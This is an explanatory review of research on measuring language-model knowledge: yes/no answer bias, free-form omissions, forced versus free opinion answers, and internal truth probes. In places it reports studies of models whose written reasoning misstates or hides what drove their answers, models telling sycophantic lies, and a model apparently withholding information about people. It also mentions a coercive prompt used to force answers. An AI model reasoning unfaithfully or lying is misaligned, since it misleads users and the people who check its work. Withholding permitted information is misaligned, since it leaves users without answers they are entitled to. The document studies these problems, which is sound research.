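Wording can also push models towards "yes". Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes-no questions in four ways. Many models said "yes" more often when the question contained a phrase that invites agreement. Models had particular trouble with questions in which a word was replaced with its opposite. Some of these tendencies were present before the models were trained to follow instructions, and that training didn't fully remove them.

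Answers to negative questions can be ambiguous. A "yes" to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" may mean that it was wrong or that it wasn't. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* had models open their reply with "yes" or "no" and continue with a full sentence. The first word, interpreted by a fixed rule, conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative ones. This ambiguity may help explain an early result in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper rewrote survey questions in the form "Wouldn't you agree that ...?" and found that the answers of nine models, now long superseded, shifted in different directions.

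### Word, position or verdict

A model that leans towards "no" could be biased towards rejecting claims, towards the word "no" itself or, if the question lists both options, towards the position in which "no" appears.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models act as survey respondents and judge 210 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The models' ratings fell on the supporting side 74.5 percent of the time on a scale from 0 to 10, but support dropped to 60.7 percent when they had to answer "yes" or "no". The word "no" can't fully explain the drop, because support also fell when the two choices were digits, to 65.7 percent when 1 meant support and 58.7 percent when 0 did. Apparently, either having only two choices lowered support or having eleven raised it.

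In a second task, the models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive, and their answers depended on how the question was worded. When they answered with the meaningless labels K and L, they called 24.6 percent positive. Asked "Is this headline positive?", they said "yes" to nearly the same share, 23.2 percent. But asked "Is this headline negative?", they said "no" to 59.3 percent.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) offers a way to measure such contradictions. Its score is the probability that a model endorses something when "yes" means endorsing it, minus the probability that it endorses the same thing when "no" means endorsing it. A consistent model scores 0, a model that always says "no" scores −1, and one that always says "yes" scores 1. For the headlines, the score is 0.232 − 0.593 = −0.36.

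Huang applied this to ten frontier models, in 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials, using moral dilemmas. Each model had to say whether it approved of a course of action, and separately whether it opposed it. The instructions listed "yes" first in half of the trials and "no" first in the rest. Averaging the two scores gives the pull of the word, and half the difference between them gives the pull of the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 with "yes" first, so it said "no" almost every time, both to approving and to opposing. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. (Some of its replies were missing, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction.)

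Changing the order can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirming, so Huang repeated the test with the letters A and B, switching which letter stood for which verdict. Sonnet 4.5's leaning almost disappeared. GPT-5.6 Luna had looked nearly consistent in the yes-no test, with a score of −0.08, but scored 0.42 in favour of the affirmative verdict when it answered with letters. It tended to affirm both that it approved of something and that it opposed it. In the yes-no test, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out this tendency.

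*Same Judgment, Different Yes*, by Huang and two colleagues, found a leaning towards "no" on plain questions in all 48 combinations of eight recent models and six languages. The leaning averaged −0.22 on the scale used here (the paper halves it to −0.11). Its size depended mostly on the particular pairing of model and language, so knowing the model alone wasn't enough to predict it. The paper also found a weaker preference for the option listed second, and another for the option that repeated the question's term.

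### Saying "no" for want of knowledge

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, studied factual questions, which, unlike moral dilemmas, have agreed answers. They first asked each model the questions in a form that didn't require a "yes" or "no", and let it say that it didn't know. Based on the responses, they sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered incorrectly and those it couldn't answer. They then asked all of them again, both as yes-no probes and as a choice between two options that meant the same as "yes" and "no".

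For each format, they took the accuracy on items where "no" was right and subtracted the accuracy on items where "yes" was right. To get their *negative bias score*, they subtracted the two-option difference from the yes-no difference and halved the result. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of the "no" items and 60 percent of the "yes" items right as yes-no probes, but 80 and 70 percent as two-option questions. The differences are 0.30 and 0.10, so the score is 0.10.

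The score was highest for questions the models couldn't answer, where it was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, and lower where they had an answer, even a wrong one. A cautious threshold can't easily explain this for items that offered a statement and its negation, since a model that doubts the statement and answers coherently should reject it in both formats.

Many of these "no" answers seem to have meant "I don't know". When the yes-no probes also allowed the answer "Unanswerable", models switched away from "no" much more readily than from "yes". On questions that Qwen 2.5 7B couldn't answer and where "yes" was correct, it switched away from 94 percent of its "no" answers and 30 percent of its "yes" answers. But it also switched away from 60 percent of its correct "no" answers on questions where it had shown that it knew the answer.

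This suggests why the studies disagree. A leaning affects a model's answers most when the model is undecided. Huang found the same with the dilemmas. A model's answers to the two opposite questions agreed when it had a firm view and conflicted when it was nearly indifferent. A model may therefore look unbiased when tested on easy facts but show a strong leaning on obscure ones. The studies also measure the leaning against different standards, such as ratings, two-option questions, opposite questions or the right answers, and there is no reason why one model should lean equally by all of them.

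The choice of wrong candidates also matters because a model that confuses similar facts, such as chart positions in neighbouring weeks, can appear to lean towards "yes". The closest thing to a general rule is that recent models lean towards "no" on plainly worded English questions whose answers they don't know, though there are exceptions, such as Luna, which leans towards affirming.

### Correcting the leaning

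To correct a model's leaning toward "yes" or "no", Bhatt and Ivanova take 100 questions, half of which have "yes" as the right answer, and average the log probabilities the model gives to "yes" and to "no" separately. On every other question, they subtract each average from that answer's log probability and pick the answer with the higher result.

Suppose the averages are −1.6 for "yes" and −0.4 for "no". On a new question, the model gives −0.9 to "yes" and −0.6 to "no", which would normally count as a "no". Subtracting the averages leaves 0.7 and −0.2, so the answer becomes "yes". The model gave "yes" a much higher probability than it usually does, although still a lower one than "no".

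On simple questions about short stories, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same yes-or-no answer about 91 percent of the time and was right on 59 percent of the questions. Correcting for this bias raised its accuracy to 88 percent. The model had already distinguished correct from incorrect candidate answers quite well, but the bias hid this. The instruction-tuned version was right on 87 percent before the correction and gained only 2 points.

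A correction fitted to one model, prompt or dataset rarely works on another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. By that standard, 10 percent of transfers between models succeeded, 10 percent between prompts and 22 percent between datasets. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of questions with known answers. A researcher studying a model's moral or political views has no right answers to balance, and has to use pairs of opposite questions like Huang's instead.

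Another approach is to retrain part of the model. Attention heads are the parts that control how much a model draws on each earlier word. Yu and colleagues looked for heads that gave more weight to "No" than to "Yes" in the instructions, regardless of the question. They retrained these heads on facts that the model had stated correctly when asked an open question but denied in a yes-no probe. Llama's hit rate on MuSiQue rose from 56 to 68 percent, while its accuracy on the open questions stayed at about 59 or 60 percent.

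The reported figures imply that the false-alarm rate also rose, from about 10 to 17 percent. So d′ stayed at 1.4 while c fell from 0.57 to 0.24, which means the retraining made the model more likely to say "yes" without changing its knowledge.

On grade-school mathematics problems, the same retraining raised Llama's hit rate from 34 to 84 percent, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from about 25 to 75 percent. The model could hardly tell right solutions from wrong ones before or after retraining, and d′ was still only about 0.3 afterwards. Retraining replaced a bias towards "no" with a stronger bias towards "yes". This looks like a large improvement when measured by F1, a common measure that combines precision with the hit rate, because F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.65.

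### Yes-no questions that need another step

Anyone who knows that a friend was born in October can work out that she was born in an even-numbered month. The answer to the open question implies the answer to the yes-no question, but a model still has to make the inference.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this under controlled conditions, with models trained on biographies of invented people. They used models that could already state the biographical facts almost perfectly, so that any failure would come from difficulty using a fact rather than from not knowing it. They then trained and tested the models on questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" The models had difficulty unless, in both training and testing, they stated the month before answering.

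A likely reason is that a model does a limited amount of computation before each token. If the first token has to be "yes" or "no", the model must both find the month and classify it before writing that token. If it writes "October" first, the month becomes part of its input, and the model only has to classify it.

A tester can tell this failure from a leaning by also asking whether the month is odd. A model that leans towards "no" will say "no" to both questions, whereas one that can't make the inference will answer more or less at random. The second model will accept right and wrong candidates about equally often even if it can state every birth month, so its d′ will be close to 0, and correcting for a leaning won't raise it. A low d′ on yes-no probes therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the fact.

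The question "Was she born in October?" avoids most of the problem, because the model only has to compare October with the birth month it has stored. Many test sets contain questions that require much more, such as "Do restaurants associate meatballs with the wrong country of origin?", which Song, Yu and Yoon used. To answer it, a model has to know where meatballs come from and where restaurants imply they come from, and then compare the two. A wrong "no" is therefore weak evidence about whether the model knows either fact.

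The 2023 experiment used models built for the purpose. Reasoning in writing before answering fixed the problem, and current models often do this. But the result still applies when a tester demands a one-word answer or reads the probability of "yes" from the first token.

### Choosing first and reasoning afterwards

Even a model that writes out its reasoning may choose its answer first. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in late 2024 on 600 problems, posed as short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Half the problems were mathematical, and half required deductions from several facts in a short story. The models tended to choose "true" or "false" before solving the problem. The table gives the results for four of the models on the deduction problems,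 in percent. We calculate d′ and c from the two columns before them, treating every wrong reply as the opposite answer.

| Model | Right answer to short-answer question | Accepts right candidate | Rejects wrong candidate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 68 | 97 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 16 | 93 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54 | 77 | 88 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 36 | 99 | 19 | 1.6 | −1.7 |

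The two GPT models produced right answers more often than they confirmed them, and the other two did the reverse. If GPT-3.5 had solved each problem first and then compared its solution with the candidate, it should have accepted about 53 percent of the right candidates. It accepted 16 percent, so it wasn't checking candidates this way.

The researchers also had people check the models' written reasoning. When the candidate was right, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 49 percent of the problems, so on at least 32 percent it reasoned correctly and still gave the wrong verdict. GPT-4o showed the opposite mismatch, rejecting 97 percent of the wrong candidates but reasoning correctly on only 68 percent of those problems. A model can correctly answer "false" without solving the problem correctly, because its own flawed solution will usually differ from the wrong candidate too. On the mathematics problems,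 GPT-4o scored between 92 and 97 percent in both formats, which left little room for either kind of mismatch.

All these models are old by now. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues also tried telling the model to solve the problem before choosing, but an answer that comes after reasoning doesn't necessarily depend on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short at various points to see whether its final answer would change. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems.

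Paired comparisons can reveal reasoning that merely defends a "yes" or "no". Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" They removed ambiguous cases, so that giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction. Frontier models of the time sometimes gave the same answer to both, with plausible reasoning each time. To do this, they changed the facts they cited or the way they compared the two things.

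Such a model might give consistent and correct figures when asked for the two values in open questions. Its yes-no answers would then not match what it has stored, and its written reasoning would hide the mismatch. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found many more cases in a reasoning model where the written reasoning misstated or omitted what had driven a choice, so training models to reason has not eliminated the problem.

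Reasoning seems to have reduced the cruder leanings in newer models. In the 2024 models that Song, Yu and Yoon tested, reasoning step by step usually made the leaning towards "no" stronger. But Huang found that substantial reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's score from −0.91 to about −0.21. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum amount of reasoning nearly removed the effect of the printed position but had no clear effect on the leaning towards a particular word. Luna's overall score stayed near −0.08 at every setting, while its hidden preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

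Testers also can't assume that a model will reason just because they asked it to. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5 percent of Huang's questions, and Sonnet 5 did none on 99.1 percent.

Huang also removed the words "yes" and "no". The models read a dilemma and stated their decision in their own words, and a separate model recorded which of the two courses of action they had chosen. Two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies. The resulting views correlated at 0.87 with the models' ratings, and equally well with their yes-no answers once opposite questions had been averaged. These correlations show that free text can avoid a bias toward a particular word. But because each dilemma still offered only two courses of action, they don't test questions where the model has to find the answer itself.

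## What free-form answers leave out

When a request lets a model choose what to mention, leaving out a fact doesn't mean the model denies it. In reply to "Tell me about France," a model could write three paragraphs on wine and the Revolution without mentioning Paris, and nobody would conclude that it believes France has no capital. But if it's asked "What is the capital of France?" and doesn't say Paris, it has got the question wrong.

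An omission is more informative for some questions than for others. The Wa, for example, live on both sides of the border between China and Myanmar. If a model names only China in answer to "Which countries do the Wa live in?", it has made a mistake, because a correct answer must include every country. If it leaves out Myanmar in answer to "Who are the Wa?", it may not have learned that Wa live there, may have failed to recall it, or may just have written about other things. The yes-no probe "Do the Wa live in Myanmar?" helps narrow down the explanations, but more than one remains possible if the model answers "yes".

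### Peoples on both sides of a border

*Knowing Is Not Telling*, by Sun, Chen and Jiang, covers nine such communities along China's south-western border, including the Wa, the Dai and the Dulong. For each one, the researchers compiled a reference card from academic sources and wrote eleven free-form prompts in English and Chinese, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people." They paired each prompt with a yes-no probe about a cross-border tie documented on the card. They gave the prompt and the probe to the model in separate contexts, so the probe couldn't prompt a mention of the tie in the free-form answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 answered every pair in both languages, giving 396 pairs of replies.

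The researchers looked for *identity ossification*, their term for describing a cross-border people as belonging to a single country. A Claude model scored each description from 1 to 3 on four points: whether it mentioned ties across the border, accepted fluid identities, described shared origins, and centred on the community instead of a state. Totals run from 4 to 12. Nine people, one from each community, also scored 144 of the descriptions. Their totals agreed fairly well with the model's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement).

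Another Claude model separately labelled the replies for five forms of single-nation framing and found at least one in 10.1 percent of GPT-5.1's English replies and 62.6 percent of DeepSeek's Chinese replies. When asked in Chinese what the Wa are, for instance, DeepSeek introduced them as one of China's ethnic minorities and described their culture at length without mentioning Myanmar's Wa State. These percentages are less reliable than the scores because Sun and colleagues chose the five labels after reading low-scoring replies, and the human annotators checked only the scores.

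The labels also cover more than omissions, since eighteen replies denied or played down a shared tradition that the card documents. When asked in Chinese whether the Dulong of China share a certain festival with the Rawang of Myanmar, GPT-5.1 replied that the festival should be described as a Dulong one, which is a factual error if the card is right. The prompt was also a yes-no question, although the model was free to answer at any length.

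### What a correct "yes" shows

Descriptions scored about the same whether the model had passed or failed the matching probe. The average was 8.50 for the 316 passed probes and 8.35 for the 80 failed ones, a difference well within chance (p = 0.696). In a repeat of the comparison with three other models, descriptions scored slightly higher where the model had failed the probe, 8.79 against 8.45, which was also within chance. If single-nation framing came from ignorance, descriptions should score reliably higher where the model passed. Sun and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge isn't the main cause and that the problem lies in how models frame what they know.

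The comparison was, if anything, biased towards finding a link, because GPT-5.1 passed more probes than DeepSeek and also wrote higher-scoring descriptions. But 80 failed probes is a small sample. If the p-value comes from an ordinary comparison of means, the data are also consistent with a true advantage of up to about 0.9 points for passed probes.

Inconsistent answers could also hide such an effect. The order of "yes" and "no" hardly mattered in the repeated runs described earlier. But DeepSeek in Chinese, which showed the most single-nation framing, gave no consistent answer to 28 percent of its probes, so whether it passed one of those was partly chance.

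A pass is also hard to interpret. Every probe asks about a tie that the card documents, so the right answer was apparently always "yes", and a model that said "yes" to everything would have passed them all. The probes therefore measure only the hit rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require also asking about ties that don't exist, such as a festival supposedly shared by two unrelated peoples.

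Even a well-founded "yes" shows only that a model recognizes a fact when the probe states it. The model might still fail to recall that fact while writing, much as GPT 5.4 confirmed basketball scores it couldn't produce. Asking "Which countries do the Wa live in?" would test recall. A model that names Myanmar in reply can recall the fact without a hint, so forgetting is a less likely reason for leaving Myanmar out of a description. The closest prompt in the study is "Where do Dai people primarily live?", but "primarily" allows a model to leave places out.

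A low framing score doesn't show disbelief either, since a reply can score low even if every statement in it is true. The reference card for the Dai gives "Dai" as the official Chinese category and "Tai" as the wider term, so a model that describes only the Dai in China may be reading the question reasonably. China officially recognises all nine communities, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a question in Chinese may elicit a ready-made national description. The English and Chinese prompts may therefore not be equivalent, and the difference between the replies doesn't show that a model holds different beliefs in the two languages.

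### Scoring what a model volunteers

Sun and colleagues decided in advance which ties a good description should include. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead ask a model for every fact it knows about a subject and check whatever it returns, a method they call *open knowledge evaluation*. The model must write its facts as short separate statements, or return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.

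For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that these texts support. *Recall* is the share of the facts in the texts that the model's statements cover. Another model did the checking and agreed with human judges 83 percent of the time. The table gives results, in percent, for four of the 20 models they tested on 500 random subjects.

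| Model | Precision | Statements contradicted by the texts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 4.7 | 26.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5 | 18.2 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 4.1 | 34.9 |

No model had higher recall than Gemini 3 Flash. Its precision looks poor mainly because the reference texts neither supported nor contradicted more than half of its statements, some of which are probably true. The texts contradicted only 4.1 percent. They are far from complete. In a check on 100 subjects, 20 web pages contained only about 41 percent of the information in 200 pages.

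A model's recall changes with the request, so low recall doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. When Giordano and Razniewski restricted GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of relations, such as a person's birthplace, its recall fell from 24.6 to 11.7 percent, while its precision rose from 54.9 to 77.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects at low reasoning effort and for 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it withhold information about people.

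Open knowledge evaluation can find errors that nobody would think to ask about. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, and the reference texts contradicted both claims. A fixed list of questions would have caught these errors only if it happened to ask about the building's architect or location. The method also shows what models make up when the prompt gives only a name. Given the names of 100 things that don't exist, such as the National Archive of Future Events, GPT-5.4 produced statements about 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

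Preset questions can reveal facts that a model knows but didn't list. They can also reveal what it rejects, which a list of facts mostly leaves out. For example, the small models that confirmed both the old and the new version of an invented fact gave only the new one when they had to produce an answer. A request for everything they knew would probably have missed the old version too. A tester could ask a model directly about the facts it left out to find out how many of them it knows, but Giordano and Razniewski didn't do this.

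### Forced and free opinions

Replies about opinions can't be checked against a reference text. Most tests show the model a statement and ask it to choose from a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with no neutral option. When the prompt didn't insist on a choice, four of the models never made a valid one, and even the most compliant model didn't make one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

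Most earlier studies had therefore ordered the model to choose an option. Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful orders, ending with a warning that if the model didn't choose, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 versions still almost never chose an option.

They also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same statements. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the statements in most versions of the questionnaire but disagreed with them in most of its texts, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so both formats forced a choice. No statement moved in the other direction, from disagreement to agreement. That suggests a general leaning towards agreeing on questionnaires or disagreeing in longer texts, more than 42 separate changes of opinion.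 The models are long out of date, but recent studies have similar problems.

#### How a forced choice can create a stance

Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.51 and "disagree" 0.49. With greedy decoding it will agree every time, and a hundred repetitions will look like a firm conviction. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" when they compared two options. Each model gave one of these neutral answers in 48 to 100 percent of cases. A test without these options would have recorded a preference each time.

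Such a preference may come from the layout of the question, since Huang found that bias towards a word or position most affects models that are nearly indifferent between the options. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an earlier finding that models' survey answers are close to random after correction for the order and labels of the options.

A neutral answer can also be hard to interpret. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research showing that people choose a middle option both when they hold a moderate view and when they are undecided. It therefore let models refuse to answer but gave them no middle option.

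#### How a free reply can hide one

A model may decline to take sides in free text even if it would consistently favour one side when forced to choose. How often it declines can also depend on the prompt. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which used questions from Swiss referendums, Gemini refused to answer 98 percent of the brief German prompts but only 13 percent of those that gave full context. The added context may have helped it form a view, or may only have made the question seem safer to answer.

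Balanced text is just as ambiguous. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write texts on 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while Grok's mostly supported the proposition on 50. GPT may have had no preference on those 77 issues, or it may have kept to an even-handed style. Grok's support isn't clear evidence of its politics either. No model mostly opposed any proposition, so the propositions' wording or selection may have encouraged agreement.

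Free text can also reveal similarities that a questionnaire misses. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) collected 156,000 replies to the Political Compass Test from six models and found that the models' written responses had more in common than their choices did. Two models may make much the same argument but choose different answers.

#### How far the two formats agree

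*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Models answered on a five-point scale and in free text of up to 50 words. Three of the tested models then scored the free text on the same scale, without being told which model had written it. For seven models with public weights, the two scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of cases. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring, since people who scored a sample of 200 texts put only 80.5 percent on the same side as the scoring models did.

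The researchers also wrote two versions of each prompt, slanted in opposite political directions. Some pairs differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others contained opposing claims, for instance that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages. The table shows the gap between replies to the two versions, in points on the five-point scale, averaged over the seven models. These averages are calculated from the published results.

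| What differed | Five-point scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded terms | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| Opposing claims | 0.76 | 1.68 |

Loaded terms affected answers more on the scale, and opposing claims affected them more in free text. But on the scale, the model had to agree or disagree with the claim itself, while in free text it got a question that presupposed the claim, such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" As Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, a model that answers by listing possible ways may not endorse the claim. So a free-text reply can also appear to take a stance that the model would reject in a yes-no probe.

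The same problem affects writing tasks. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 mini's replies were more one-sided when users wanted help with writing than when they made other requests. If a user asks for an essay against a tax and the model writes one, the essay mostly shows that the model follows instructions.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used the forced-choice Political Compass Test for millions of replies because free text on that scale would have taken too much computation. The test's answers are also easy to compare across models. Easy comparison may be enough for a study of how models differ, but it doesn't make any one answer a good report of what a model believes.

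None of these studies quite compares yes-no probes with open questions. The question "Should the UK provide military assistance to the Ukrainian government?" names a policy whether the model replies with a number or a paragraph. An open question, such as "What should the UK do about the war in Ukraine?", would leave the model to come up with a policy itself. If the model didn't mention military aid, that wouldn't mean it opposed the idea, just as leaving Myanmar out of a description of the Wa doesn't mean denying that they live there.

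A tester who suspects that a balanced reply hides a view can still check by forcing a choice, using opposite questions and reversed options like Huang's. A model with a settled preference should keep choosing the same side.

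## Reading answers from a model's internal activity

A model's reply can differ from what the model has stored because the model leans towards "no", fails to recall the information or tends to stay neutral. Some researchers therefore look at the computation behind the reply. As a model processes a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, and updates the vector at each of several dozen layers. These vectors are the model's internal activity. Researchers can normally read them only if the model's weights are public or the researchers work for its developer.

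### Training an internal probe

An *internal probe* is a small classifier that reads one property, here truth, from these vectors. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, describe the usual way to train one. They took statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar topics, each labelled true or false. They ran every statement through a model and recorded the vector at the last token, where the model has already processed the whole statement. Then they fitted a classifier to the vectors from one layer. In its most common form, the classifier computes

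P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where *h* is the vector, *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector, and *b* is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the numbers after each has been multiplied by its weight. If a vector had only the two numbers 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum in the exponent would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and P(true) would be 0.82. Training chooses the weights and the constant so that true statements get high values and false ones low values. The researchers then test the classifier on statements it hasn't seen.

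To check that the classifier wasn't creating the difference itself, Bao and colleagues repeated its training on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. They scored each classifier by the share of true-false pairs in which the true statement got the higher value, so guessing scores 0.5. On new statements about animals, four kinds of classifier scored 1.0 with the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random one.

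An internal probe gives one number for one claim, so it suits questions with two possible answers. It can rate "Paris is the capital of France", but it can't produce an answer to "What is the capital of France?" To use it on an open question, a tester has to list candidate answers and rate each one, just as with yes-no probes. Unlike a yes-no probe, it doesn't require the model to output "yes" or "no", so a preference for one of those words matters less.

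### Truth or something close to it

Burns and colleagues made this approach popular in 2022 with a method that needed no labels. They took yes-no questions, attached each of the two answers in turn, and searched the model's activity for a direction along which the two probabilities added up to 1. Truth has this property, because if "yes" is right then "no" is wrong, but so do other things, such as what most people would say, and the method doesn't show which of these the direction represents. Later researchers mostly went back to labelled statements.

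Labels don't fully solve the problem. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann reported that classifiers trained on plain statements failed on the same statements with "not" added, which shouldn't happen if the classifiers track truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found an extreme version of this failure in layers 4 to 10, where classifiers trained on simple facts separated true from false almost perfectly but misclassified nearly all the negated versions. We would expect this from a classifier that detects whether "Paris" and "France" belong together and ignores the word "not". In the middle layers, classifiers trained the same way handled negation well.

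Bao and colleagues argue that these failures come more from the models than from the classifiers. On negated statements, their classifiers did better than chance for none of six topics with Llama 2 7B, four with Llama 3.1 8B, and all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

### From statements to answers

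Comparing an internal probe with an open question requires a classifier that works on answers as well as statements. Bao and colleagues trained classifiers on single statements, using Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on two sets of questions. They used a right and a wrong option for each question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 20 answers that the model generated for each question from TriviaQA. They report that the classifiers worked on both sets well enough to filter out many of the model's unreliable answers.

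*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Classifiers trained on one task generally failed on others, except between some tasks whose classifiers relied on overlapping parts of the vector. This study used the last layer and Bao and colleagues used a middle one, which may explain some of the disagreement, since the results on negation show how much the choice of layer matters.

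Transfer also depends on why a statement is false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that classifiers for Llama 3.3 70B carried over well between five kinds of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A classifier trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the model's activity contained a usable signal that classifiers trained on narrower sets of examples missed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that a classifier trained on bare statements can also struggle when the same model is chatting with a user.

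An internal probe trained on statements may not work on answers, so a tester has to check it on labelled examples in the format of the test. None of these results covers long free-form replies like the descriptions of the Wa. A paragraph contains many claims, so a single reading at the end wouldn't show which of them the model's activity represents as true.

### Three ways to rank the same answers

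In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of transfer by training an internal probe on questions with answers. They compared the probe with the answers the same model produces and the answers it confirms. They used about 1,700 questions on who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each produced 1,000 randomly sampled answers to every question, and the researchers added the right answer if the model had never produced it. Another model marked the answers.

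They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher) / (all pairs).

The score can come from any readout. The first source was the probability of the model producing the answer, with and without a correction for length. The second was a yes-no probe, the probability of the model responding "correct" when shown an answer and asked whether it was correct or incorrect. The third was the internal probe, which read the model's activity after the question and the answer.

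The table shows Gemma's answers to their example question, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "correct" | Internal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
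| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The internal probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. But with a threshold of one half for accepting an answer, it would reject all six, while the yes-no probe would accept four, two of them wrong. K measures only ranking, so a perfect K doesn't mean the probe would accept the right answers. K also compares only answers to the same question, so a bias that raises or lowers all their scores equally doesn't affect it.

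As in this example, the yes-no probe ranked answers better than the probability of producing them did, and the internal probe ranked them better still, for every combination of model and question type. The internal probe's average K was 57 percent higher than that of the best other method for Gemma and 14 percent higher for Llama. The average increase over the three models was 40 percent, which implies about 49 percent for Mistral. Llama's increase was small because its yes-no answers were already good.

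On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 of a model's answers were wrong. For some of these questions, the internal probe ranked the right answer first once the researchers added it to the list. These cases made up 9 percent of all questions, or 7.2 percent counting only those where the model gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers' counts for the questions about spouses imply more than 200 different answers per question, and a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

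#### What the training adds

A trained classifier might supply information that the model lacks. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the classifier couldn't have learned the test answers. They also used a simple linear classifier and only 2,000 training questions, and half as many gave almost the same result. Information such as whom a person in the test set married must therefore come from the model.

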